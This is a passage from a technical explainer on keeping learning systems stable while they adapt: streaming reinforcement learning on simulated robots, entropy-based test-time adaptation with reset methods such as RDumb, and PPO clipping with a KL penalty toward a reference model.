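| Streaming with the overshoot limit | 94% (64%) | 81% (31%) | 42% (11%) |
| The same, with Adam-style scaling | 97% (75%) | 66% (18%) | 37% (10%) |
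| The same, with scaling and normalised layers | 86% (54%) | 85% (44%) | 68% (28%) |

The comparison with Adam isn't entirely fair, since the Adam version had no trace. Vitchutripop and colleagues also had to tune it to avoid a collapse before the change, which favours settings that adapt slowly afterwards. The same trade-off applied to PPO. When they skipped the period before the change and used a slightly higher learning rate, PPO's best success rate with a jammed leg rose to 49%.

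Streaming worked less well when a robot arm had to push a cube to a new position. The settings from the walking robot made learning diverge even before the goal moved, so Vitchutripop and colleagues had to retune the overshoot limit. The best method then reached a success rate of 78%, but every method later fell to around 20%. A deployed robot would need a way to detect the peak and stop updating. On a harder task, in which a humanoid with impaired joints moved a box, the best success rate was below 25%, compared with 8% without adaptation.

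### Adapting without labels

A classifier in use often gets no correct answers at all. A camera's images may turn foggy or noisy, for example, with nobody there to label them. Test-time adaptation updates the model anyway, usually by making its predictions more confident. The standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_i$,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

and a method called Tent adjusts some of the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce it. If an image gets probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "wolf", the entropy is 0.67. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.33, whether or not the animal is a dog. This can help, because a model's first guess is often right. But entropy is also zero if the model calls every image a dog with complete certainty, and no label ever arrives to correct it.

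In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images with gradually changing distortions. They kept the difficulty constant, so a fall in accuracy meant the model had become worse. They also proposed RDumb, a method that returns the model to its original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The table gives average accuracies for the same type of network, along with results on an older benchmark a tenth as long.

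| Method | Older benchmark | Long streams, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA: skips uncertain and repetitive images | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA: ETA plus a pull towards the original weights | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb: ETA's objective plus resets | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

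ETA looked like the best existing method on the shorter benchmark but collapsed on the longer one. Six of the seven existing methods that update weights by gradient descent scored below the unadapted model at one or more difficulty levels. The seventh, EATA, did so only with another type of network, scoring 38.5% on the medium streams against the unadapted model's 42.0%. RDumb scored 50.2% in the same test.

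A reset discards useful adaptation along with the damage. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy right after each reset and argues that no fixed interval suits every case. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the model only when the entropy or distribution of its predictions drifts too far. On the medium streams, this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over fixed resets, although each run had only a million images. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) describes an alternative to resets that beat RDumb at every reset interval tested, on data where the same conditions kept returning.

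All these tests used image classifiers, so they don't settle how a language model would behave if it kept updating on unlabelled text. But such a model could also become more confident in its own mistakes.

### Limits on how far a policy can move

In reinforcement learning, a bad update affects the next data as well as the next prediction, because the policy chooses the actions. PPO therefore limits how much it gains from changing an action's probability. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when PPO collected the data, and let $A$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. PPO maximises the average of

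$$\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function moves $r$ to the nearest value in the range. With ε = 0.2 and a good action, the formula stops rewarding a higher probability once $r$ reaches 1.2, so the gradient from that action becomes zero.

The ratio $r$ can still go past 1.2, because the network shares its weights across situations and updates for other situations can change it. Adam's running average also keeps moving a parameter after its gradient has vanished, by a total of about nine normal steps if the gradient was steady before. In Elsayed and colleagues' 20-million-step tests on simulated robots, PPO's performance eventually declined on every task despite clipping.

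The streaming method of Sharifnassab and colleagues instead sets the typical size of a policy change. It changes the logarithm of the action's probability in proportion to the advantage, so if a typical advantage changes it by 0.05, one three times as large changes it by 0.15, which raises the probability by about 16%. This isn't a hard limit either, so a rare large advantage can still cause a large change.

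Developers also use clipping to train language models. Each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the reward often comes from a model of human preferences or an automatic check of the answer. Ellis and colleagues tested their change to Adam only on games, but they suggest testing it on language models trained with human feedback.

Clipping can't prevent slow drift, because $r$ starts again at 1 whenever the learner collects new data. If a token's probability starts at 1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of 20 rounds, it ends at 38%. A common remedy is to compare the model with a fixed reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The objective is then the expected reward minus λ times the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the reference. If $q_i$ is the reference probability of response $i$ and $R_i$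 is its reward, the best possible probabilities are

$$p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{R_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{R_j/\lambda}}$$

This is Hedge's formula with a learning rate of $1/\lambda$, the reference probabilities as starting weights and negative rewards as losses. A network trained by gradient steps may not reach this solution, but the formula shows how strongly the penalty acts. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. The first ends up with a probability of 73% with λ = 1 and 99.995% with λ = 0.1, even if the reward was a mistake.
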